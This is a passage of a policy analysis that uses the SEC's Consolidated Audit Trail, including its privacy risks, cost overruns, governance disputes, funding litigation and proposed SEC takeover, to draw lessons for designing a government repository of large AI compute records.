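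The SROs also tried to limit what they would owe after a breach. Their reporting agreement with brokers originally capped CAT LLC's liability at the fees a broker had paid that year or $500, whichever was lower. SIFMA challenged the cap in 2020, and the SROs stopped insisting on it. They then asked the SEC to approve a limit as part of the plan, which it refused to do in October 2021. The brokers had the stronger argument, because the law required them to hand over the data and gave them no control over its security. If the SEC takes over the CAT, recovering losses may get harder, since the federal government is generally immune from damages claims unless Congress has allowed them. A law that creates a compute repository should therefore specify who compensates an operator or customer after a breach.

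### What compute records would reveal

Most large compute customers are companies, so a compute repository would hold little personal data if its reporting threshold were high enough. At the illustrative speed used earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Few people spend that much privately. A threshold of 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about $42,000, would include many university groups and some individuals. Lowering the threshold would therefore increase the volume of data and raise more of the concerns in *Davidson*.

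Companies' records are sensitive because they could reveal trade secrets or information that bears on national security. The table lists what an outsider could learn from some of the fields proposed in the previous section.

| Information in the job record | What it could reveal | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and running time | A model's approximate cost and when it might appear | Competitors, investors |
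| Utilization | How efficiently a developer trains | Competitors |
| Run numbers and checkpoint fingerprints | Failed attempts, and which models share a base | Competitors |
| Site and electricity meter | Where a valuable model is, and when | Spies, saboteurs |
| Chip serial numbers | Which machines to target | Spies |
| Stated purpose | Research plans or work for a government | Competitors, foreign governments |

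Replacing the customer's name with a code would protect little of this. The CAT's customers include about 4.2 million US companies and other legal entities, so most of them are hard to single out. But perhaps a dozen companies could run a 90-day job on 50,000 chips. If the record also gave the job's location as a particular site in Texas, a reader could probably identify the customer from press releases and building permits. The code would then link that customer to all its other jobs.

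Changing the code every few months would limit the damage, but the regulator would then need a list connecting the old and new codes, and intruders would look for that list. Making the records less precise would make it harder to add up a customer's compute. Suppose each job's compute appears only as a range, and a customer has three jobs of between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. The total could be anything from 6 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the regulator could not tell whether the customer had passed 10²⁶.

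A compute repository should identify customers openly to the few people allowed to use it. The CAT does something similar for companies that have legal entity identifiers (LEIs), which are 20-character codes that anyone can look up in a public register. It no longer holds these companies' names but still collects their LEIs. CAT LLC told the SEC that fewer than 1 percent of the US legal entities in the CAT have an LEI, compared with about a quarter of the foreign ones. A compute regulator could require every large customer to get one, which would be a small burden for a company that spends millions on chips. Scrambling the LEIs would not hide the customers' identities, because an attacker could run every LEI in the public register through the same formula and match the results.

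Even a public identifier would not prevent the CAT's problem with foreign customers, because each subsidiary can have its own LEI. A developer might use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP through a Delaware company at one operator and the same amount through a Singapore company at another. The total exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither company reaches that alone. The record should therefore also name the parent company. Since a contractor might rent the chips, it should name anyone else who directs the job as well. The CAT's definition of a customer similarly includes the account holder and anyone else authorized to give the broker trading instructions.

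Controlling access would then be the main protection. The CAT is a poor model here because its users include exchanges, which are commercial companies. Data Boiler Technologies, commenting on the 2026 order, asked whether exchanges could use customer codes and other non-public data to attract orders. The concern would be greater for compute, since some cloud operators develop AI models and also rent chips to rival developers. If operators ran the repository together, as the SROs run the CAT, each could learn its rivals' training schedules. FINRA says one advantage of having the SEC control the CAT is that the agency is not a commercial entity. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 proposal would allow only authorized regulatory staff to use the data, and only for regulatory purposes.

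For compute, the authorized staff could be a few dozen government employees. The system could show them only customers above the threshold by default and require a second person's approval before anyone opened other records. It could also forbid bulk downloads, since a store this small would not need outside copies for analysis. Jobs for intelligence agencies or the military would probably need a separate classified store, since exempting these jobs would give other customers a reason to claim the same exemption.

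Explicit authority from Congress would make collecting customer information easier to defend. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies, and lasted only until the next president revoked the order. Companies could still challenge a statute under the Fourth Amendment, but in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge from banks that had to report large cash transactions. A rule that covers only large computing jobs is closer to the banks' duty than to the CAT, which collects every order, regardless of size.

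### Public-records requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. If a compute repository belonged to an agency, competitors and journalists could ask for its contents, and the agency would need a legal reason to refuse. Hiring a private contractor to run the repository would not necessarily avoid this, because the act also covers records that a contractor manages for an agency.

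FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption protects information that a company customarily keeps private, at least when the government has promised secrecy. Utilization figures should qualify easily, but the size of a cluster might not if the company has announced it in a press release. The agency would have to examine claims for exemption field by field, and an official could release information that is harmless alone but identifies a customer when combined with other public facts.

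Congress could protect the records more reliably by exempting them by name. FOIA allows this, but any law passed since late 2009 must cite the FOIA paragraph that permits such exemptions. The new law should also limit when the regulator may share the records with other agencies or with parties in lawsuits, since a FOIA exemption does not block a subpoena. Otherwise, a developer that sued a rival could try to obtain the rival's job records from the regulator.

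Complete secrecy would make it hard for the public to judge whether the repository was worth having. *OHGOOD* would make its register of chips public by default, but information about who owns chips is less sensitive than a record of when and how they were used. A compute regulator could publish national totals instead, but if only two developers contributed to a figure, each could subtract its own compute and learn the other's. With three, any two could pool their numbers and work out the third's. Statistical agencies withhold totals that come from too few companies to prevent this, and a compute regulator might have to withhold many of its regional figures too.

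## Estimating and containing the cost

The public can't judge whether a repository is worth having without also knowing its cost. The CAT's early forecast was far too low. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the database would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, and an appeals court later criticized the agency for relying on that estimate. The SROs' initial 2025 budget was about $249 million. By March 2026 they had cut the yearly figure to $147 million, mostly by storing less data and processing it fewer times.

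### Running, building and reporting

The SEC's $55.8 million covered only running the central database. The SROs also had to build it, and the firms that report to it had to set up and run their own reporting systems.

Running costs are the best documented of the three. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026), which publishes a FINRA filing on CAT fees, compares four budgets line by line. The table groups the smaller lines and gives amounts in millions of dollars.

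| Cost | 2025, as of May 2025 | 2025, as of November 2025 | 2026, as of December 2025 | 2026, as of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosting | 159.2 | 122.1 | 81.9 | 77.5 |
| Operating the order database | 30.8 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 29.8 |
| Operating the customer database | 20.7 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| New development and software license | 4.9 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Legal | 7.4 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
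| Consulting, insurance and other | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Interest income | 0 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| Total | 228.3 | 187.6 | 156.4 | 147.0 |

Amazon Web Services provides the cloud hosting, and FINRA CAT gets most of the money for operating the two databases. The cost of cloud hosting fell by $81.7 million between the first column and the last, slightly more than the total did, so all other costs combined stayed about the same.

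CAT LLC's fees are a poor guide to these costs. Its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) projects $15.1 million in fees, about a tenth of expenses. CAT LLC plans to cover the rest from a reserve that stood at $155 million in January, more than a year's costs.

Building costs are harder to isolate because brokers began reporting in 2020, while the SROs were still adding functions. A comment letter to the SEC, *2023 CAT Funding Proposal* (2023), put the costs to be allocated by the end of 2024 at over a billion dollars. Cloud hosting accounted for $399 million from 2022 to 2024. If other running costs were about $69 million a year, as in the May 2025 budget, they would have added $207 million. That leaves roughly $400 million for the years before 2022, when the SROs built the system and ran its first phases. This estimate is rough because it relies on a round number from a letter opposing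 the proposed funding arrangements. In May 2026, CAT LLC was still trying to recover some of those early costs from brokers, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026).

None of these budgets include firms' own costs, which may be the largest of the three. Citadel Securities' estimate of billions comes from a company that has fought the CAT's funding in court, but a large total is plausible. If each of the 3,200 firms that FINRA oversees spent an illustrative $100,000 a year on reporting, the total would be $320 million, more than twice the CAT's 2026 budget. A regulator that considers only its own budget could therefore miss most of the cost of its rule.

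### How far volume explains the overrun

The SEC has mainly blamed trading volume. The plan required a system able to take in more than 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion over a year of 252 trading days. Firms and exchanges reported 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total averages about 611 billion a day, more than ten times the planned figure. The daily average was 792 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The busiest day on record was 7 April 2025, with 1.45 trillion events.

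Options quotes grew especially fast. SEC staff calculated that the median daily number of published options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Quotes can multiply because one share has many options, each with its own strike price and expiry date. For example, a share with 20 expiry dates and 50 strike prices has 2,000 options, counting both the right to buy and the right to sell. If the share price moves by a cent and ten market makers adjust all their prices, they produce 20,000 new quotes, even if nobody trades.

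The cost per event gives some support to the SEC's explanation. The 2016 estimate works out to about $3.80 per million records. The first 2025 budget works out to about $1.60 per million, based on the 154 trillion events in 2024. The CAT cost much less per event than the SEC had expected, but it handled far more events.

Extra volume accounts for roughly 85 percent of the gap between the 2016 estimate and the May 2025 budget. Everything in that budget except cloud hosting cost about $69 million. At the 2024 rate of about $0.88 per million events, hosting the planned 14.6 trillion events would have cost about $13 million, for a total of $82 million instead of the $228 million budgeted. The true share is probably lower than 85 percent, because a smaller system would have cost more per event.

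Volume cannot explain the remainder. FINRA CAT's fixed operating fees for 2026 are about $50 million, and legal costs add almost $9 million. These two items, which exclude the cost of storing orders, exceed the SEC's original estimate for the whole system. US consumer prices have risen by roughly a third since 2016, which explains part of the difference, but the estimate still allowed little for the staff, security and legal work that the CAT needs at any volume.

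The cost per event also depends on the system's design. From 2022 to 2024 the number of events grew by 41 percent while cloud fees barely changed, at $136 million, $128 million and $135 million. CAT LLC credits improvements it and FINRA CAT made to the system. Cloud hosting costs then fell by half between the May 2025 and March 2026 budgets, although CAT LLC's forecast for 2026 assumes order data will grow by 35 percent a year. If the SROs could halve the bill while volumes rose, much of the earlier bill came from decisions about what to do with each record.

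It is harder to say who was responsible for those decisions. CAT LLC told the SEC that the plan's requirements left it little discretion and that larger savings needed the agency's approval. This is true of the largest cuts, which came through SEC orders, but the SROs also found savings without new permission. They cut the 2025 budget by $61 million in two steps and attributed only about $30 million of first-year savings to the SEC's 2024 order. They credited the rest to other improvements, though some of it may only reflect an overly cautious first budget.

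SIFMA blames the overruns on the CAT's funding and on "insular decision making" by the SROs. The dates on CAT LLC's *CAT Financial and Operating Budget* page suggest that outsiders had little chance to challenge spending in advance. The company published its third-quarter 2022 budget on 27 October, after the quarter had ended, and its 2024 budget in July of that year. The SROs may have approved these budgets earlier. CAT LLC published its first budgets for 2025 and 2026 before each year began.

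The contract with FINRA CAT may also have weakened the pressure to economize. FINRA CAT gets a fixed price for its own work but passes Amazon's charges on to CAT LLC, so it doesn't lose money when the cloud bill grows. SIFMA's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of Amendment* argues that putting the CAT in the SEC's own budget would give a better incentive to control costs. That seems likely to help, since the SEC would have to find the money for the requirements it writes, though it would not make those requirements cheaper to meet.

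The SEC has become more critical of the arrangement. In March 2026 it wrote that costs had exceeded the estimate "due largely" to trading activity. A month later, the SEC's *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) attributed the excess to trading activity "in part". In November, when the SEC proposed to take over the system, its chairman spoke of "persistent concerns with cost overruns, funding, and governance". The evidence fits the later statements better. Trading volume made the cost several times larger than the forecast, and the system's design then made it perhaps twice as large as regulators needed.

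### What the savings orders removed

The SEC approved four main sets of cuts between December 2024 and March 2026.

| Order | What it removed | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Links for options market makers' quotes, costly storage of working files older than 15 days, test data older than three months | About $20 million at first, later raised to $30 million |
| September 2025 | Routine early links, weekly re-processing of late records, some search functions, data older than five years | Not included in the 2025 budget |
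| January 2026 | Customers' names, addresses and birth dates | $7 million to $9 million |
| March 2026 | Data older than three years, market makers' quotes older than six months, some other processing | $50 million to $70 million below the 2025 budget |

The savings in the last column overlap. The March 2026 order made permanent much of what the September 2025 order had allowed as an exemption, so adding the rows would count some cuts twice. The budgets give a more reliable total. From the first 2025 budget to the revised 2026 budget, the CAT's yearly cost fell by about $102 million, which agrees with the SEC's claim of more than $100 million.

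The budgets do not divide cloud spending between storage, processing and linking, but the estimates for individual measures give some idea of the split. Katten's *The CAT's New Diet* puts the savings from deleting old data at $23.5 million to $32 million a year, the largest item in the March 2026 order. The next largest was reducing the re-processing of late records, at $12.5 million to $17 million. Early links seem to have cost much less. If each $8,000 to $12,000 request covers one trading day, producing early links every trading day would cost $2 million to $3 million a year.

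The cloud bill covers more than regulators' searches. CAT LLC told the SEC that about two-thirds of cloud fees go to production systems, the ones in live use. The rest goes to other copies of the system, such as those for development and testing. On the 2024 bill, that remaining third would be about $45 million, not far below the original estimate for the whole CAT.

Deleting old data saves less when volumes are growing, because older years hold less data. The SEC originally required the CAT to keep data for six years. If volume grows by 35 percent a year, cutting that to three years would reduce the amount stored by about 29 percent, compared with 50 percent if volume were constant. The six-month limit on market makers' quotes can save more for each month of data it removes, because it also applies to recent years, which have the most data.

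The customer database has not yet produced a comparable saving. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* reports that changes to the database should save up to $6 million in cloud hosting and $7 million in FINRA CAT's fees. But the March 2026 budget allows $21.3 million for operating it, the same as the December budget. This is 14 percent of the CAT's total cost and goes mainly toward the customer code. CAT LLC asked for comments on abolishing the code but did not formally propose it. Regulators need the code to follow a customer across brokers, so this may be the part of the budget they can least do without.

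Some of the proposed savings would have moved costs to the firms instead of eliminating them. CAT LLC's first version of the March 2026 amendment would have saved $70 million to $90 million a year. Members of its advisory committee, SIFMA and the Financial Information Forum objected that parts of it would raise firms' compliance costs, and CAT LLC submitted a milder version that would save $55 million to $73 million. The difference is $15 million to $17 million a year, or about $5,000 for each of the 3,200 firms that FINRA oversees. CAT LLC was probably right to drop the measures, because they would have made the whole system more expensive if they had cost the average firm more than that, for example by taking a week or two of a programmer's time each year.

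The March 2026 order also added what the SEC calls a spending cap, although it sets no maximum amount. Instead, the SROs need the SEC's approval for any change to the CAT's functions or operations that would materially increase its costs. FindKnowDo lists exceptions for changes that maintain existing functions, protect the system or save money. The cap should stop the SROs from adding expensive features without outside review, but it does not limit the costs of rising volumes, which caused most of the original overrun.

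Rising volume could therefore cancel out the savings without anyone breaking the cap. Between 2022 and 2024, the cloud cost per event fell by about 16 percent a year. If that continued while volume grew by 35 percent a year, cloud fees would rise by about 13 percent a year and double in under six years. Some exchanges also want to trade for much longer each day, which would add events. A firmer limit would require the operator to propose cuts whenever the forecast bill exceeded a set amount, whatever the cause.

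In December 2025, CAT LLC budgeted $17.2 million for cloud hosting in the following January and February. The actual bill was $12.8 million, about a quarter less, because volumes were lower than expected and FINRA CAT had shut down some functions. If an operator with years of data can miss by that much over two months, a compute regulator should not trust a single cost figure for the next ten years. It would do better to publish a range and state the volume assumed at each end.

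### How much data compute records would produce

A compute repository's data volume would depend mainly on how much detail operators had to report. The estimates below are illustrative and are not based on measurements of real clusters. They assume 1,000 clusters averaging 10,000 AI chips each, or 10 million chips in total.

If each cluster produced 10,000 job events a day, such as the starts, pauses and ends proposed earlier, the repository would receive 10 million records a day, about 1/60,000 of the CAT's daily average in 2024. A rule that covered only large customers would lower this number further by leaving out most of these jobs. If every chip instead sent one reading a second, the repository would receive 864 billion records a day, more than the CAT.

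The table adds two levels of detail between these extremes. The last column shows the estimated annual cost, based on the CAT's 2024 cloud cost of $0.88 per million events and 365 days of events a year.

| What operators send | Records per day | Compared with the CAT in 2024 | Cloud cost per year at the CAT's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 job events per cluster per day | 10 million | About 60,000 times fewer | $3,200 |
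| One reading per chip per hour | 240 million | About 2,500 times fewer | $77,000 |
| One reading per chip per minute | 14.4 billion | About 40 times fewer | $4.6 million |
| One reading per chip per second | 864 billion | 1.4 times as many | $280 million |

These costs are only for comparing the levels. Chip readings should be cheaper to handle than orders, because nobody has to match them with another company's reports and repetitive numbers compress well. But if each reading needed 100 bytes, enough for several measurements and a chip number, a year of readings every second would still fill about 32 petabytes before compression. The CAT's designers expected their whole repository to grow to a little over 29 petabytes. At 1,000 bytes each, a year of job events would take less than 4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

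For the least detailed option, staff would cost far more than data. Thirty staff at $250,000 each, again an illustrative figure, would cost $7.5 million a year, more than 2,000 times the cloud bill in the table. The regulator would also need secure systems, lawyers and independent security tests. The CAT's costs other than cloud hosting are about $70 million a year, so an estimate based only on a repository's data volume could be much too low. Much of that $70 million pays for services to thousands of reporting firms, so a compute repository with a few dozen operators should need far less.

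Operators' reporting costs would probably exceed the cloud bill too. If the 105 operators in the earlier example each spent $200,000 a year, the total would be $21 million. An operator that could copy most fields from its scheduler would spend less, while one that had to connect its billing and scheduling systems could spend much more, at least in the first year.

Because there are far fewer compute operators than firms reporting to the CAT, a compute regulator can ask operators to do more of the work, such as converting their records to a common format or averaging chip readings before sending them. A measure that saves the central system $15 million but adds $10,000 to each reporter's costs would cost the CAT's 3,200 firms $32 million in total, but would cost 105 operators only about $1 million. Shifting this work would make the regulator depend more on operators to do the calculations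 honestly.

Averaging removes most of the data but keeps what a regulator needs to estimate a job's size. The formula for total computation uses average utilization, so one average for a 90-day job can replace almost 7.8 million readings from each chip. Averaging also removes the second-by-second detail that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to recognize training.

The regulator could collect those readings only from chips running the largest jobs. One reading a second from 50,000 chips over 90 days makes about 389 billion records, less than the CAT took in on an average day in 2024. At the CAT's cloud fees per record, they would cost about $340,000. Ten such jobs would cost $3.4 million, compared with $280 million to collect readings from every chip for a year. Most of the $280 million would go to storing readings from small jobs and idle machines.

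Detail also affects how long a regulator can afford to keep its records. Some compute records could be useful for longer than the CAT's three years, because developers may keep building on a base model long after they trained it. Job events are small enough to keep for decades if the law allows. The regulator could delete readings taken every second after a few months, once it has checked the jobs they describe.

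Regulators can also easily ask for more detail later. An official who wants better evidence may see little difference between one reading a minute and one a second, but the change would multiply the volume of data by 60 even if operators bought no more chips. A rule that fixes the reporting interval and requires the regulator to publish a new cost estimate before shortening it would control this growth better than a cap on spending alone.

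## Deciding who owns, governs and pays for the repository

A published cost estimate restrains spending only if the people who choose the requirements also have to raise the money. The SEC set the requirements for the CAT, while the SROs owned the system and voted on its budget, and brokers had to pay much of the bill without a vote. In June 2026, eleven years after the SROs filed their first funding proposal, they still had no permanent way to pay for the database. The SEC now proposes to take control of it and run it with money from Congress.

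### Votes and complaints

The SROs own CAT LLC in equal shares (SEC, 2023). Each SRO appoints one member of the operating committee and has one vote, however much trading it oversees. In its June 2026 letter, FINRA counted 28 votes and said that key decisions, including changes to the plan, major contracts, lawsuits and fees, need 19. Four companies that each own several exchanges control 21 of the votes, and according to FINRA each company's exchanges vote together.

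Ten votes can block a key decision because the remaining 18 are too few to pass it. The SEC's notice of a September 2025 funding proposal lists six exchanges in the Nasdaq group, five in the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) group and four in the MIAX group. That leaves six for Cboe, the other large group.

| Who votes together | Votes | Can pass a key decision | Can block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four exchange groups | 21 | Yes | Yes |
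| Nasdaq, Cboe and NYSE | 17 | No | Yes |
| Nasdaq and Cboe | 12 | No | Yes |
| Nasdaq and MIAX | 10 | No | Yes |
| NYSE and MIAX | 9 | No | No |
| FINRA and the six other SROs outside the groups | 7 | No | No |

FINRA objects that it has one vote although it oversees brokers' off-exchange trading, which is more than 40 percent of US share volume. A company that owns six exchanges has six votes, even if some of them are small.

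Brokers have no votes. The plan gives them seats, alongside investors and others, on a 14-member advisory committee that can only comment on decisions. Many of their complaints are about money. FIA PTG's *Making the Case for Congressional Oversight Over CAT Funding* (2023), an essay by the association of firms that trade with their own money, put the cost at more than $15 million a month and called for a capped budget with government audits.

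The SROs also have a grievance. They lent CAT LLC $915 million to build and run a system the SEC had ordered, on the understanding that brokers would share the cost. By June 2026, CAT LLC had recovered only a fraction of the brokers' share. FINRA argues that much of the expense came from Rule 613, the SEC's conditions for approving the plan, and later interpretations by SEC staff. The SEC is one of the main users of the data, but it did not have to pay for the features it required.

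These complaints are compatible. The SEC could add a requirement at the SROs' expense, the SROs could approve a budget hoping that brokers would repay most of it, and brokers could only object or sue. In August 2010, two years before the agency adopted Rule 613, FINRA warned the SEC that making continual technical changes through a joint plan would be "difficult and inefficient". FINRA operated OATS and so had an interest in a different arrangement, but its prediction was right.

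### Early funding models and the 2023 order

The first funding model divided the cost between brokers and trading venues. *Consolidated Audit Proposed Funding Model* (2021), a note from the compliance firm Waystone, explains that the charges depended partly on message traffic (the number of orders, quotes and other messages a firm sends) and partly on market share.

A message fee charges the firms that create work for the system, but it can discourage useful trading. In the earlier example, a one-cent move in a share price led ten options market makers to send 2,000 new quotes each, and no trades resulted. Each would owe fees on 2,000 messages that had earned it nothing. Some market makers might respond by quoting fewer options or updating their prices less often, which would make trading more expensive for investors.

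The SROs proposed a revised model in 2021, and several industry groups objected to the split or asked for more detail. CAT LLC could not collect anything from brokers under either version. It was first able to do so in September 2023, when the SEC approved the Executed Share Model, which charges for completed trades rather than messages.

Under that model, the broker that executes for the buyer, the broker that executes for the seller, and an SRO each owe a third of the fee on a trade. The SRO is the exchange where the trade takes place, or FINRA if it takes place off an exchange. CAT LLC began charging brokers for trades in September 2024 and added a separate fee for past costs in October.

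Charging for trades is simpler and does not penalize quoting, but it separates a firm's fee from the cost the firm causes. A market maker that sends a million quotes and trades 1,000 shares owes the same as an investor's broker that sends one order for 1,000 shares, though storing the quotes costs far more. The fee gives firms no reason to send less data.

### The 2025 ruling and the second attempt

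The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, and Citadel Securities challenged the 2023 order in the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 25 July 2025, in *American Securities Association v. SEC*, the court overturned the order on two grounds.

The SEC had failed to explain why brokers might have to pay the SROs' third as well as their own two-thirds. The order did not stop an exchange from raising its members' fees to recover what it paid for the CAT. If the CAT cost $150 million in a year, brokers would pay $100 million directly and the SROs $50 million. If the SROs passed on their whole share, brokers would pay all $150 million despite the three-way split.

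The court also faulted the SEC for relying on an outdated economic analysis from 2016, when the agency forecast annual costs of $55.8 million. At the $15 million a month that FIA PTG reported, the cost in 2023 was at least $180 million a year, more than three times the forecast. An analysis based on the old figure could not show how the fees would affect brokers or competition between them.

Both grounds concerned the SEC's reasoning, so neither would stop it from charging brokers. The agency could approve a similar split of costs again if it explained the pass-through and updated its analysis.

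The ruling also raised the question of what to do with money CAT LLC already held. Citadel Securities filed a petition over this reserve, which probably came largely from fees charged under the overturned order. Using the reserve to keep fees low in 2026 returns some of the money to brokers as a group, but not necessarily to those who paid it. A firm that traded heavily in 2025 and little in 2026 would get back much less than it contributed.

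CAT LLC filed a new version of the Executed Share Model on 5 September 2025, six weeks after the ruling. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) records that the agency opened proceedings in November and approved the model with its own changes on 16 March 2026. The order again divides the fee three ways, but CAT LLC cannot bill brokers under it after 31 March 2028. If no replacement is ready by then, the SROs will have to pay about $12 million a month themselves, based on the 2026 budget, or ask the SEC for another order.

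Opponents have filed a second petition for review, No. 26-10936. No ruling on it appears to be public. The SEC's takeover could make the dispute irrelevant to future fees, but brokers could still want a refund of what they have paid since CAT LLC resumed billing, starting with trades made in May 2026.

### One trade at the 2026 rate

The fee for each of the three parties is

*fee* = *r* × *E*

where *r* is the published rate and *E* is the number of executed equivalent shares. One listed share counts as one. An option contract usually counts as 100, because it covers 100 shares, while a share that no exchange lists counts as only 0.01, because such shares often trade in huge numbers for a fraction of a cent each.

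The rate for May to December 2026 is $0.000001, according to a MIAX options exchange filing published by the SEC (2026). FINRA (2026) made a parallel filing for its own members. In the earlier example of a linked order, Broker B bought 600 shares on Exchange 1, so it owes 600 × $0.000001, or $0.0006. The seller's broker and Exchange 1 each owe the same amount, so CAT LLC collects $0.0018 in total. Broker A, which took the customer's order, owes nothing directly, though Broker B may charge it.

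| Trade | Executed equivalent shares | Each party pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 listed shares | 600 | $0.0006 | $0.0018 |
| 50 option contracts | 5,000 | $0.005 | $0.015 |
| 1 million listed shares | 1 million | $1 | $3 |
| 1 million unlisted shares | 10,000 | $0.01 | $0.03 |

These small amounts add up because Americans trade so many shares. If all of the $15.1 million in fees that CAT LLC projects for 2026 comes from this charge, that implies about 5 trillion executed equivalent shares in eight months.

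If trading continued at the same pace, the total for a full year would be about 7.5 trillion executed equivalent shares. To pay the whole $147 million budget from fees, without drawing on the reserve, each party would have to be charged about $0.0000065 per executed equivalent share, between six and seven times the current rate.

### The proposal of 20 November 2026

In April 2026 the SEC published its concept release, which asked, among other things, whether the agency should own and operate the CAT itself. The release drew hundreds of comments, according to Roland's *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (2026). SIFMA (2026) wanted the SEC to take over the funding immediately and the system later. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) names FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and the exchange MEMX as other supporters of paying for the CAT from congressional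 appropriations. Nasdaq and Cboe together hold 12 of the 28 votes, so two of the companies with the most influence over the system were willing to change how it was funded.

On 20 November, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 613 and replace it with a new Rule 17a-26. Now, the SEC orders the SROs to run the CAT, and the SROs write rules that compel their members to report to it. Under the new rule, the SEC would directly order brokers, exchanges and FINRA to report to the agency "or its designee", meaning a contractor.

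Brokers would report substantially the same information as today. According to Katten, the SEC anticipates that they could keep their present formats and technical specifications. Instead of meeting the current limits on error rates, each broker would need a written policy for correcting errors and would have to review it at least once a year. Most business clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time, according to Legis1. Two timestamps from different firms would then have to differ by more than 100 milliseconds to show which event came first, under the rule for comparing clocks given earlier.

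The SROs would have to seek approval to cancel the CAT NMS Plan and their own reporting rules. The SEC also anticipates a sale and transfer of the CAT's assets, a contract with the designee and new advisory committees. It has not settled the terms of the transfer or named the designee. SIFMA has suggested that FINRA CAT could continue to run the system, which would avoid another change of contractor like the one in 2019.

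The SROs' loans could make the price of the assets contentious. FINRA wants the SROs to receive compensation in the transition for what they have spent, including the share of past costs that brokers still owe. If brokers owed two-thirds of the $915 million, their share would be $610 million, though the actual amount depends on which costs the SEC lets the SROs recover and how much brokers have already paid. A $610 million settlement would exceed four years of the CAT's current budget.

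The SEC would pay the CAT's running costs from its annual appropriation and recover the money through fees under section 31 of the Exchange Act. The process has five steps:

1. The SEC includes the CAT in its budget request.
2. Congress decides how much the agency may spend.
3. The SEC sets a fee rate that should bring in the amount of its appropriation.
4. The SROs pay that rate twice a year on the dollar value of certain sales of securities.
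5. The SROs recover the money from their members, who may charge their customers.

By FINRA's figures, trading in listed shares averaged $828.1 billion a day in 2025, or about $207 trillion over 250 trading days. Spreading the CAT's $147 million over that amount would add about 71 cents to the fee on each $1 million of sales. Someone who sold $20,000 of shares would pay about 1.4 cents for the CAT if the SRO and the broker passed on the whole charge.

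The change would also redistribute the cost, because section 31 fees depend on the value of a sale, while fees under the current Executed Share Model depend on the number of shares. A sale of 10,000 shares at $2 and a sale of 100 shares at $200 are both worth $20,000, so they would incur the same section 31 fee. Under the current model, the fee for the first sale is 100 times the fee for the second.

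Katten warns firms not to expect the cost to disappear, since the SEC acknowledges that the SROs will probably pass the fees on. Brokers and investors could then bear the full cost, an outcome the SEC failed to justify in 2023. The legal position would still be stronger, because Congress wrote section 31 and would vote on the spending every year.

### Arguments about direct SEC control

FINRA, like SIFMA, argues that the SEC would control costs better if it had to justify them itself. An official who wanted to keep another year of data would have to weigh its cost against that of more examiners or lawyers. The SEC could also change a contract without agreement among 28 voters, and CAT LLC, which has its own lawyers and consultants, could close.

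The recent savings only partly support this argument. The SEC and the SROs cut the yearly cost by about $100 million while the SROs still owned the system, so the old arrangement allowed better decisions once an SEC chairman made them a priority. The SEC also produced the 2016 forecast, which proved much too low. Ownership would give the SEC a stronger reason to economize, but a future chairman could still ask for expensive features and persuade Congress to pay.

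The plan's wide support among companies is also unsurprising. SIFMA (2026) welcomed it in November. SIFMA's members would stop receiving CAT invoices, and the exchanges would no longer have to lend money to CAT LLC. Those who ultimately paid through section 31 fees would hardly notice the difference.

Better Markets, the group that opposed removing customers' names, supports SEC control of the CAT. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026) reports that the group wants the agency to secure a source of funding before it completes the takeover. The group points to the SEC's proposal, in which the agency acknowledges that uncertain appropriations could disrupt the CAT and that a shortfall could force the CAT to compete with other SEC programs for money.

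The CAT's $147 million would be about 7 percent of an SEC budget of roughly $2 billion. If Congress froze that budget for a year while the CAT's cloud bill grew by 13 percent, the rate worked out earlier from past trends, the SEC would have to find another $10 million, the cost of 40 staff at $250,000 each. It could dismiss people, cut other programs or collect less data.

A government shutdown could cause a more sudden problem. When Congress fails to pass a spending law in time, agencies generally must suspend work that isn't necessary to protect life or property. The shutdown of October and November 2025 lasted 43 days, and the SEC sent most of its staff home. The CAT did not depend on money from Congress, because a private company owned it. If a similar shutdown stopped reporting for 30 trading days, regulators would miss about 18 trillion events at the 2024 average, or firms would have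 to store them and send them later.

The effect of a government shutdown would depend largely on the contract. If the SEC had already committed a full year's payment to the operator, the CAT could keep collecting data, though few officials would be there to search it. Congress could also let the agency carry unspent money from one year to the next. The SEC should settle how to keep the CAT running before it takes over, because an interruption would be most damaging during a market crash.

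Annual funding from Congress would also give opponents of the CAT a chance each year to end it. SWARK Today's *Cotton leads 22 members of Congress in court challenge* quotes Senator Tom Cotton, who wants to end the program and objects that Congress never authorized or paid for it. Funding from Congress would partly answer that objection. But if his side won a majority, it could cut the funding without having to win a lawsuit such as *Davidson*.

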